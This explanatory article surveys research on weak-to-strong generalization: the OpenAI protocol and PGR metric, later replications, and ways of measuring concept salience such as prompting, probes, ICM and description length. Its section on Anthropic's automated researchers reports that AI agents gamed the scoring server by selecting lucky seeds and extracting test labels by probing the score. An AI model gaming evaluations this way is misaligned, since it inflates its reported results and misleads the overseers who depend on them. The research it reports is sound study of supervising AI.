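# Concept salience in weak-to-strong generalization: human-level and superhuman tasks

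## The experiment and the doubt about it

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trained on a less capable model's flawed answers becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could train an AI system whose work they cannot judge. No such system existed, so they used a small language model to stand in for the people and a large one to stand in for the system. The large model outperformed the small one in almost every pairing they tried.

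One explanation is that the large model had already learned the relevant distinction, such as true versus false, from the human writing in its training data, so even poor answers were enough to elicit it. If so, the result depends heavily on the distinction being present in human writing. Future systems may have abilities that no human writing displays, and poor answers might be much less effective at eliciting those.

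### Models, labels and weak supervisors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. A procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely next time. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but does not readily follow instructions. Developers therefore finetune the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. An example usually pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. The label might be "positive" for a film review, or "wrong" for a proposed answer to a science question. Finetuning makes the model more likely to give answers that match the labels, even when the labels are incorrect.

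Many of the labels used to train chat assistants come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Raters could still label such code, and their labels would carry some information, but many would be wrong.

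The wrong ones would not be random either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) singles out tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples come from AI safety research, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another model's intentions. People can label some things well without a clear test. They recognise photographs of buses, for example, although nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph one of a bus. But when reviewers share a blind spot, training on their approval removes only the errors they notice. Such reviewers are weak supervisors, because their labels are better than guesses but worse than what the model in training could achieve, and their errors follow a pattern.

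### The protocol

The OpenAI experiment needs a task for which the experimenters already have the correct labels. Suppose the task is to read a science question with a proposed answer and judge whether the answer is right.

The experimenters split the questions in half. They finetune a small base model on one half with the correct labels, and this model becomes the **weak supervisor**. They then run it on the other half and keep its predictions, including the mistakes, as weak labels. In the language tasks, these labels are probabilities, such as an 80% chance that an answer is right, rather than simple right-or-wrong marks.

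Next they finetune a much larger base model, the **strong student**, on those weak labels. It receives no ground-truth labels during training.

Finally, they finetune another copy of the large base model on correct labels. Its score is the **strong ceiling**, which represents what the large model can do with error-free supervision. The experimenters test all three models on the same questions, none of which appeared in training, and score the answers against the correct labels.

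Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, a series of base models with the same general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

It is not obvious that the student should ever beat the supervisor. Finetuning rewards it for agreeing with the weak labels, some of which are wrong, so a student that learned to match them perfectly would repeat every mistake. Burns and colleagues point out that this should happen with unlimited training data. They hoped the student would do better because of its pretraining. A large base model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether code does what a user asked for. If so, the supervisor only has to get the student to use what it already knows,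 which is called elicitation. The approach relies on elicitation being easier than teaching.

To measure how well the bet pays off, the paper defines the **performance gap recovered**, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, its student answers 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has gained 15 points over its supervisor out of a possible 30. The PGR is therefore 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

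PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 60, 61 and 62% also give 0.5, but with a gap that small, a chance difference of one point in the student's score would move the PGR to 0 or 1. Calculating PGR also requires a ceiling, which depends on correct labels, so experimenters can compute it only for tasks whose answers somebody can already check, which are not the tasks that motivated the work.

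### What plain finetuning achieved

The main test used 22 public language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, sentiment and similar topics. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing would score 50%. Then they finetuned students on the weak labels, with no special technique to correct for the labels' errors.

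The students outperformed their supervisors almost everywhere. PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. As expected, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor. On the language tasks it also rose with the size of the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. This is more surprising, because a larger student has a larger gap to recover and no better guidance. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as student size increased. A modified training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student.

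Reward modelling went much worse. In this task, the model reads a conversation and two candidate replies and predicts which reply people prefer. The second model in RLHF does the same job, and this is the task in the paper closest to how companies train assistants. OpenAI used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Plain finetuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not fully explain why the results on the preference task and the language tasks differed so much, and left the question for future work.

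The research group EleutherAI has replicated OpenAI's language result, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student with eight billion (Llama 3 8B). PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement; on four others, supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. EleutherAI then tried to improve on these results by having the student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, by changing the training objective in several ways, and by filtering out suspicious labels. None of these methods helped consistently. EleutherAI took this as a sign that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about such tasks. If so, wherever a student still falls short of its ceiling, the correct labels must have taught the ceiling model something new, and the ceiling would then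 overstate how much there was to elicit.

### Where the results stand in 2026

Preference prediction remained hard for more than two years after the OpenAI paper. Anthropic then gave the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base, eight times its size, as the student. The task, like OpenAI's reward modelling, was to pick the better of two replies in a chat. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best.

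Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a loosely worded starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They proposed methods, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days (about 800 agent-hours) and roughly $18,000, their best method reached 0.97. If that score is taken at face value, a student trained with the help of a model an eighth of its size did almost as well as it would have with correct labels.

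The winning score should be discounted somewhat because it is the best of many tries. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became part of their search. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score moved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but this does not remove the inflation that comes from repeated selection on one test set.

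Transfer to other tasks is the better evidence, since the agents had not optimized the methods there. The researchers applied two of the strongest methods from the chat task to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not redesign the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is about double what the human-tuned methods scored on code but half what the same method scored elsewhere. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the fact that the method relied heavily on the answers the student gives before any finetuning, which were much poorer on code.

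The researchers adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and to data on which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which is within the noise. Accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The technical report identifies it as a different method, one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task, so the null result is not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

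The way the 0.78 method works also helps explain why it failed. Before any finetuning, it prompts the student to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders of presentation. It then uses these answers and the supervisor's confidence to estimate which examples the supervisor probably got wrong, and combines the two sources into corrected labels. The student trains on these labels, and the cycle repeats with the improved student's predictions. The method therefore needs the student's initial preferences to be usable. Wen and colleagues found that on the production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct anything. They suspect their prompting was too crude, since the model only chose between the letters A and B, without reasoning first.

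Anthropic's line of work has since moved to a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measure those faults, and the paper distinguishes them from tasks that people find hard to supervise.

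### The doubt

All of these students had an advantage that a superhuman model may lack, because they had probably trained on many examples of humans doing the task well before they received any weak labels. For example, one of the 22 language datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that similar questions very likely appear in the GPT-4 models' pretraining data, for instance on online forums where people ask and answer them. The weak labels therefore only had to indicate which familiar human activity the experimenters wanted. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage.

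The same doubt applies to newer experiments. Wen and colleagues took care that a model could not solve their datasets by remembering answers from pretraining, a sensible precaution that addresses a narrower problem. A student can still have learned how to check an unfamiliar mathematical solution from the large amount of human text in which people check one another's solutions. The failure of one method on code is consistent with this doubt, because the method failed where the student's untrained answers were poor.

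Suppose the assistant with its million lines of code can tell whether the program is safe, although no human can. It could not have learned this by reading text from people who had the ability, because there were none. It might have developed the ability as a by-product of predicting text, or through trial and error in reinforcement learning. Human raters would then supply labels that are often wrong, for a judgement that appears nowhere in human writing. Burns and colleagues expected such an ability to be harder to elicit, but they offered this as an intuition and had no experiment that settled it. Simply repeating their protocol could not settle it either, because without correct labels there is no ceiling and therefore no PGR. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task on which nobody can evaluate performance.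 The students in these experiments may have done well because they had already seen examples of humans doing the tasks, and no such examples will exist for superhuman tasks.

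## What it means for a concept to be salient

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak-to-strong training may work when the concept behind a task is already "salient" to the strong student. A concept is a way of sorting cases, such as true against false, that a model can represent internally. It is salient if the model readily uses it when the supervision pointing to it is sparse or poor. This definition is rough. Burns and colleagues left finding a good one as an open problem, and researchers have since used several measures that do not always agree.

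### Absent, faint or salient

A model may lack a concept altogether, in which case it has to learn the concept from the labels. It may have the concept faintly, meaning that the relevant information is somewhere in its weights but affects its answers unreliably. Or the concept may be salient, so that a few examples or a fairly poor set of labels is enough to make the model classify by it. Faint and salient concepts differ in degree.

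There is some evidence that the faint state is real. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked language models as they were finetuned on the identifier codes of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard medical vocabulary. Some codes were latent, meaning that the pretrained model held information about them but did not reliably produce them when it always gave its most likely output. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a code. A model may therefore be much closer to learning one code than another, even if it gets both wrong. But each code is a single fact, and a concept that sorts thousands of cases may behave differently.

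*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model in which a concept is faint and one in which it is absent can score the same before training, and that both scores can rise with more data. The type of training doesn't show which state the model was in either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation if it only makes behaviours already within the base model's reach more reliable. Finetuning on examples and reinforcement learning can each do that, and a better score after either one doesn't show whether the model has learned something new.

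### Asking the model

The simplest test of salience is to prompt the model, without changing its weights, and see how well it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes several labelled examples before the question.

On seven of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts, five-example prompts and finetuning, all with correct labels. Prompting worked poorly at most model sizes but improved steeply among the largest. For the largest models, five-example prompts worked about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks. Five yes-or-no answers are far too few to teach reading comprehension, so these models must already have had most of the abilities the tasks required. Accuracy dropped when the five labels came from a weak supervisor, but the largest students still did about as well as with plain finetuning on weak labels,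 or better.

A good score on a short prompt is therefore decent evidence of salience, but a bad score is harder to interpret because the prompt may have caused it. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that a stray space at the end of a prompt made Llama base models less accurate. These models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that stops after a space tends to continue with a number. The stray space doesn't affect what the models learned about the subject in training.

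The same researchers also tried few-shot prompts with random labels. They used three datasets: proposed solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chat replies, one of which is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on mathematics and 13 on misconceptions, compared with no examples. On chat replies, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a point of accuracy with correct labels. Overall, random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct examples.

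Shrivastava and colleagues explain that examples make the task's concept more salient even if their labels are meaningless, and that examples also show the model what form the answer should take. If most of the gain comes from learning the format, such as answering "True" or "False", then the concept was already salient and the zero-shot score was misleading. On mathematics, at least, the labels did matter. Accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with sixteen correctly labelled examples.

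Burns and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning, because a prompt works best when the task looks like something likely to appear in a document. If they are right, prompting could work badly on superhuman tasks, where the pretraining data may contain no examples of anyone applying the concept, even if finetuning works well. They hoped to test this later.

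### Looking inside with a linear probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "true" if the total is above a threshold. Experimenters fit the probe's weights on labelled cases and leave the model unchanged. If the probe is accurate, the activations already represent the concept in a form that takes very little computation to extract.

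Burns and colleagues proposed this as one possible measure of salience. On a subset of the language tasks, they obtained these average accuracies with a strong model:

| What the experimenters did | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fitted a probe to the base model with correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuned the model on weak labels, then fitted a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuned the model on correct labels | 82% |

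The ten-point difference between the first and last rows means that the base model's final activations do not represent most of these concepts completely linearly. The middle row is more surprising, because training on a weak supervisor's answers, many of them wrong, made the correct distinction easier to read and closed six of the ten points. Both probes learned from correct labels, and the only difference was that one of the models had first trained on the weak supervisor's answers. The probe on that model was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students that had only had weak-to-strong finetuning.

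Training on weak labels can apparently make a concept more salient even when many of the labels are wrong. Training strengthens the internal features that help predict the labels. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the model already has a feature that tracks the truth, that feature alone predicts 70% of the labels, while predicting the supervisor's mistakes may require several other features. The finetuned model's answers reflect all of these features, but a probe fitted on correct labels can pick out the one that tracks the truth. Burns and colleagues cite a similar result from research on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers while their activations represented the intended concept surprisingly well.

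However, they probed only the final layer. The base model may have represented the truth clearly in an earlier layer, in which case finetuning could have carried that information forward without making it any clearer. A more basic weakness is that probing shows whether someone with the correct answers can find the concept in the model, whereas salience is about what the model does without being given those answers. For example, a probe could presumably detect whether a text mentions the sun, but that wouldn't show whether the model would consider the sun when judging the text's quality.

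### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an Anthropic paper that predates the one on automated researchers. If a set of labels follows a single concept that the model understands, the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM searches for labels with this property, and the experimenters use them like human labels, for finetuning or as examples in a prompt.

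The search tries to maximise a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $D$ is a set of cases $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. For each case, the model is given all the other cases with their labels, and the algorithm records the log probability the model assigns to the proposed label. The sum of these log probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labels. $I(D)$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The score includes $I(D)$ because if every label were "true", the labels would be very easy to predict.

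Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (passing a program's automatic checks by cheating) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label four statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If exactly one in each pair is true, four labellings remain. Two of these are mixed, such as the one in which honesty is more harmless than lying but cheating on tests is more harmless than honest work. No ordinary idea of harmlessness fits both judgements, so seeing one judgement does not help the model predict the other. Of the other two labellings, one makes statements 2 and 4 true and the other makes 1 and 3 true. The second is consistent but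 reverses the usual meaning of harmlessness, and the model assigns it a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means.

For example, if the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the logs of those probabilities add up to about −0.4. If it gives each label in a second labelling a probability of only 0.3, the logs add up to about −4.8, so the first labelling is preferred.

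ICM can't try every labelling of thousands of cases, so it starts with a few randomly labelled cases, typically eight, and builds from there. At each step it picks a case, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled cases, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $|\Delta|$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-|\Delta|/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and gradually declines. The search can therefore accept a lower score early on to escape a bad start, but it rarely does so later. It can also relabel earlier cases. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

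Llama models finetuned on ICM's labels reached 77.0% on mathematics and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models finetuned on correct labels. On chat replies they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models finetuned on human annotators' labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained with that reward model did as well on average as one trained with a reward model based on production-grade human labels. In the automated-researcher study, the same base model's prompted preferences looked too weak to use. The two studies' data may well have differed, but the contrast is another reason not to trust a poor prompting score.

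In one check, Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with a second set that was equally accurate but had its errors scattered at random, using each set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels always did substantially better. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would mostly fall where the model itself misjudges a case, and the labels would still describe one consistent concept, whereas random errors would make that concept less clear. How well a set of labels elicits a concept would then depend on the pattern of its errors as well as their number.

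### Description length, and doubts about ICM

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a complete labelling as the log of the joint probability the model gives to all its labels. In information theory, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to describe, so a labelling to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. A more coherent labelling therefore has a shorter description, given what the model learned in pretraining.

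The theory also covers cases where some correct labels are available. It then picks the labelling with the highest accuracy on those labels, minus a penalty:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$L$ is the description length in bits, $N$ is the number of correct labels, and $\delta$ is a small permitted chance that the guarantee fails. A labelling with a longer description has to fit the known labels better to be chosen, but this disadvantage shrinks as labels accumulate. If the formula is read as a definition, a concept is salient when $L$ is small, and the formula explains why such a concept needs few labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guarantee on worst-case accuracy is best when the model's expectations closely match the process that generates the right answers, so the method should fail where pretraining has given the model the wrong expectations. The theorem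 gives a lower bound on accuracy and does not predict its actual level. It also does not apply exactly to ICM, which predicts each label from all the others instead of only from those before it.

Mutual predictability may matter less in practice than Wen and colleagues thought. They considered it the main reason for ICM's success. Shrivastava and colleagues studied the algorithm's parts and used two of them to build a method that needs much less compute. It uses the model's predictions from one round of prompting as the examples for the next, and it removes contradictions between predictions. Without any explicit search for mutual predictability, this method recovered 83–100% of the gap to prompting with correct labels, and 91–99% of the gap when they used it for finetuning. The two accounts are partly compatible, since repeated prompting often makes the labels more predictable from one another.

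They also found problems with the original results. When they ran the published ICM code on the chat replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction check relied on the correct labels. It required all the false answers to a question to receive the same predicted label, so a confident prediction for one of them also settled the others. The 90.9% result on that dataset is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

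The near-tie with correct labels also depends on the size of the training set. Wen and colleagues used roughly 2,000 examples per task. With about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels improved by around ten points, while the unsupervised methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell towards chance. Shrivastava and colleagues had not tested ICM itself at that size. Their explanation is that the model learns something new in larger training runs. If so, unsupervised methods recover the salient part of a task, but the model could learn a good deal more about it.

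### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail, based on an imagined person who particularly likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun", which they always labelled as the better poem. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was then told to judge which poem in each pair was better, with no hint of the rule. ICM did no better than chance.

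The model surely has the concept, since detecting the word "sun" in a poem is trivial for a language model of that size. But nothing in the instruction connects the sun with quality, so a human reader would have failed too. ICM searches for labels that make sense together as answers to the question it has been given. When the question is "which poem is better?", labels based on imagery or rhythm meet that criterion, but labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun do not.

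Salience therefore depends on the concept and the model, and also on how the task is described and which other concepts could sort the same cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the methods tested followed the strongest competing concept even when the prompt asked for something else.

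Weak-to-strong training could still succeed on the poems, because a weak supervisor provides some outside labels and ICM had none. Given a few hundred pairs labelled mostly according to the sun rule, a strong student would probably find the rule quickly, since the word appears in the text. The model already had the concept and lacked only an indication that it was the relevant one. If a concept is faint, the model may be unable to apply it even when the indication is clear. For example, the question "is this program safe?" clearly refers to safety, but an assistant that writes a million lines of code might have only a faint grasp of safety in such a large program. Or it might have a precise concept of some dangerous flaw for which people have no word, so none of their questions would refer to it. The answers could be poor in either case, but the two problems would need different remedies.

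### Counting the bits that training supplies

A newer group of measures asks how much a model has to learn before it performs a task well. Donoway and colleagues define a quantity called excess description length (EDL). The model meets the training labels one at a time. Before it trains on each label, the experimenters record how surprised it is, as the number of bits $\ell_i = -\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that label. After training, they measure its average surprise $L_{\text{test}}$ on new cases. EDL adds up the differences:

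$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Two models can have identical scores before and after training on the same yes-or-no task but very different EDLs. For example, both might start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end at 0.2 bits. If the first gets there after five labels, its EDL is about 5 × 0.8, or 4 bits. If the second improves steadily over a thousand labels, with an average excess of 0.4 bits, its EDL is about 400 bits. The first model evidently only needed to be pointed to a concept it already had, while the second had to learn much more.

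*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance if the model already has the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures the size of the change to the model. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions a modern language model can have, recovered up to half of the performance gap.

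These are better than a zero-shot score for telling faint concepts from absent ones. But a low EDL is ambiguous by itself. Random labels also give a value near zero, because the model learns nothing from them that carries over to new cases, and so would a concept that training failed to teach. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format, as in the prompting experiments. The number of bits therefore has to be interpreted alongside the gain in accuracy.

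The larger limitation for weak-to-strong generalization is that EDL compares training labels with test labels from the same source. If both come from a weak supervisor, EDL measures how well the student has learned the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. If both are correct, it measures how little correct supervision is needed to elicit the concept. Even if a few correct labels are enough to elicit a concept, the student could still learn something else instead when a third of the labels are wrong.

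### Raising salience directly

None of these measurements shows that salience makes weak-to-strong generalization succeed. Salience might only correlate with something else that does, such as general ability. The natural test is to make a concept more salient without revealing any answers and see whether PGR rises.

Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, where plain finetuning had done poorly. They drew on an earlier finding that a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently, even without sentiment labels. Before the usual weak-to-strong training, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies in the ChatGPT comparison data, including the replies that raters had ranked worst. The student did not see which replies people had preferred.

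PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Also stopping training at the best point, which could be identified only by using the correct labels, brought PGR to about 30–40%, comparable to the results on the language tasks and chess.

This is what one would expect if salience helps, but Burns and colleagues point out a problem. Humans or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have trained on good examples of the task it would be tested on, much as in pretraining leakage. It could have learned from the texts what good replies tend to look like, without any preference labels. The higher PGR would then come from learning something new rather than from the salience of a concept the student already had. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but left that experiment for later.

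The experiment measured accuracy and PGR but did not separately check whether the preference concept had become more salient. Extra practice with chat transcripts might help a student in other ways, such as by familiarizing it with their layout and subject matter. The labels in the random-label prompts could not reveal the right answers, but learning the answer format remains a possible explanation there too.

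A more convincing test would train one student on replies written by weaker models and another on an equal amount of unrelated chat text. Fitting probes for human preference before and after this training would show whether the concept had become easier to read, and the usual weak-to-strong training would show whether PGR had also risen. If the first student improved on both measures and the second on neither, salience would be a much more plausible cause.

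## Why a well-represented concept can survive bad labels

The experiments so far have not isolated the effect of salience, but a simplified mathematical model can do so by changing only how strongly the student represents a concept. In this model, the student filters out its supervisor's errors if it represents the target concept more strongly than it represents the errors, and makes them worse if it represents the errors more strongly.

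### A toy example

Here is an invented illustration, which comes from none of the papers cited. Suppose the right answer to each case is "yes" when a number $t$ is positive and "no" when it is negative. The supervisor's labels mix this target with an unrelated number $e$, which stands for whatever misleads the supervisor:

$$w = 0.8\,t + 0.6\,e$$

Both $t$ and $e$ follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The label has the same sign as the target in 79.5% of cases. (The signs of two such variables with correlation $r$ agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, and here $r$ is 0.8.)

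The student's representation contains both numbers, but at different scales, as $s_t t$ and $s_e e$. A large scale means that the representation gives the variable a prominent place. The student learns to predict the labels by ridge regression, which means that it picks the coefficients $b_t$ and $b_e$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w - b_t s_t t - b_e s_e e)^2\big] + b_t^2 + b_e^2$$

The last two terms penalize large coefficients. A variable at a large scale needs only a small coefficient to affect the prediction, so the student can use it with little penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $b_t$ to zero gives $b_t = 0.8\,s_t/(s_t^2+1)$. The target's contribution to the prediction is therefore $0.8\,t$ multiplied by $s_t^2/(s_t^2+1)$. The error's contribution shrinks by the same factor, with the error's scale in place of $s_t$.

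| Target's $s^2$ | Error's $s^2$ | Student's prediction | Agreement in sign with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | $0.64t + 0.12e$ | 94.1% |
| 1 | 1 | $0.40t + 0.30e$ | 79.5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | $0.16t + 0.48e$ | 60.2% |
| 4 | 0 (missing) | $0.64t$ | 100% |
| 0 (missing) | 4 | $0.48e$ | 50% |

All five students train on the same labels and are never given a correct one. The first does far better than its supervisor, the second does no better, and the third does far worse. A student improves on its supervisor only when the target's scale is larger than the error's, so making both scales much larger would not help the second student. If the target is missing from the representation, the student can only guess, and more labels would not help.

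The first student's agreement with the target also depends on the penalty. It would be 84.0% with a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, and 79.5% with no penalty, because the student would then reproduce the labels exactly. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty, since gradient descent fits the prominent variables first.

### The student gains at least as much as it disagrees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general result for tasks in which the answer is a number. Let $f$ be the target, $g$ the supervisor and $h$ the student. Write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions $a$ and $b$ over all cases, and let $F$ be the set of functions that the student can express. The theorem makes three assumptions:

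- $F$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $F$ is also in $F$. This holds if the experimenters freeze the student's representation and train only a final linear layer.
- $h$ is the function in $F$ closest to $g$, so the student fits the weak labels as well as it can.
- $f$ is in $F$, so the student could express the target exactly.

It follows that

$$\|h-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|h-g\|^2$$

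Charikar and colleagues call the student's disagreement with the supervisor the misfit. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof is short. Start at $h$ and move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $f$, which gives the function $h + \lambda(f-h)$. Both $h$ and $f$ are in $F$, so by convexity this function is too. It cannot be closer to $g$ than $h$ is, because $h$ is the closest function in $F$. Therefore

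$$\|h + \lambda(f-h) - g\|^2 \ge \|h-g\|^2$$

Write $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the average product of two functions. Expanding the left side and cancelling leaves

$$2\lambda\langle f-h,\,h-g\rangle + \lambda^2\|f-h\|^2 \ge 0$$

Divide by $\lambda$ and let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The second term vanishes, so $\langle f-h,\,h-g\rangle \ge 0$. Now split the supervisor's error at $h$:

$$\|f-g\|^2 = \|f-h\|^2 + \|h-g\|^2 + 2\langle f-h,\,h-g\rangle$$

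The last term is not negative, so dropping it can only make the right side smaller. Rearranging gives the theorem.

The first step relies on the assumption that the target $f$ is in $F$. If it were not, the small move towards $f$ might also leave $F$, and the student might be unable to make it. The toy example, this time with no penalty, shows why disagreement is a good sign only when the student can represent the target. If the representation contains only $t$, the student learns $0.8t$, the closest it can get to the labels. Its disagreement with the supervisor is 0.36, and its error is the supervisor's error of 0.40 minus that disagreement, or 0.04. If the representation contains only $e$, the student learns $0.6e$, and the disagreement rises to 0.64. The formula would then give an impossible error of −0.24, while the true error is 1.36.

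A student that fits the weak labels perfectly has zero disagreement with the supervisor, so it gains nothing. The theorem therefore requires a student that can express the target but not all of the supervisor's errors.

That condition is stricter than salience and cruder, because it treats the target as either expressible or not. In the third row of the table, the student could express the target in principle, but doing so would take a larger coefficient than the penalty allows. It disagrees with its supervisor by 0.424, and its error is 0.936, more than double the supervisor's. When training is limited, a weakly represented concept can therefore have the same effect as a missing one.

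Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for the case where the target may be partly out of reach. For a student that fits an unpenalised linear layer, the reduction in error is

$$\|(g-f)_\perp\|^2 - \|f_\perp\|^2$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of a function that the student cannot express. The student benefits from being unable to express the supervisor's errors and suffers from being unable to express the target. Whatever error it can express, it inherits in full.

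Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone is not enough to tell which term is larger. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, but different targets. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second. Telling the worlds apart requires some correct labels, which is a problem for tasks where no human can supply them.

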